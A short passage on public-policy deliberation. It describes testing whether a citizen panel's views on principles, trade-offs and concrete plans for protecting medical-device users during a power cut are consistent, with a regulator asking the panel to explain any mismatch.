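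Baker and colleagues suggest studying people's views about principles, policies and individual patients separately, then checking whether those views are consistent. For the power cut, experts could work out the turning points, and a panel could say whether people at medical risk deserve special protection, how many other homes it would cut off for an hour to keep one device user's power on, and whether it would choose plan P or plan Q. If the panel endorsed protection but gave a number below 250 and chose P, the regulator could ask it to explain. The regulator might learn that members had assumed every ventilator had a battery that would last the evening.
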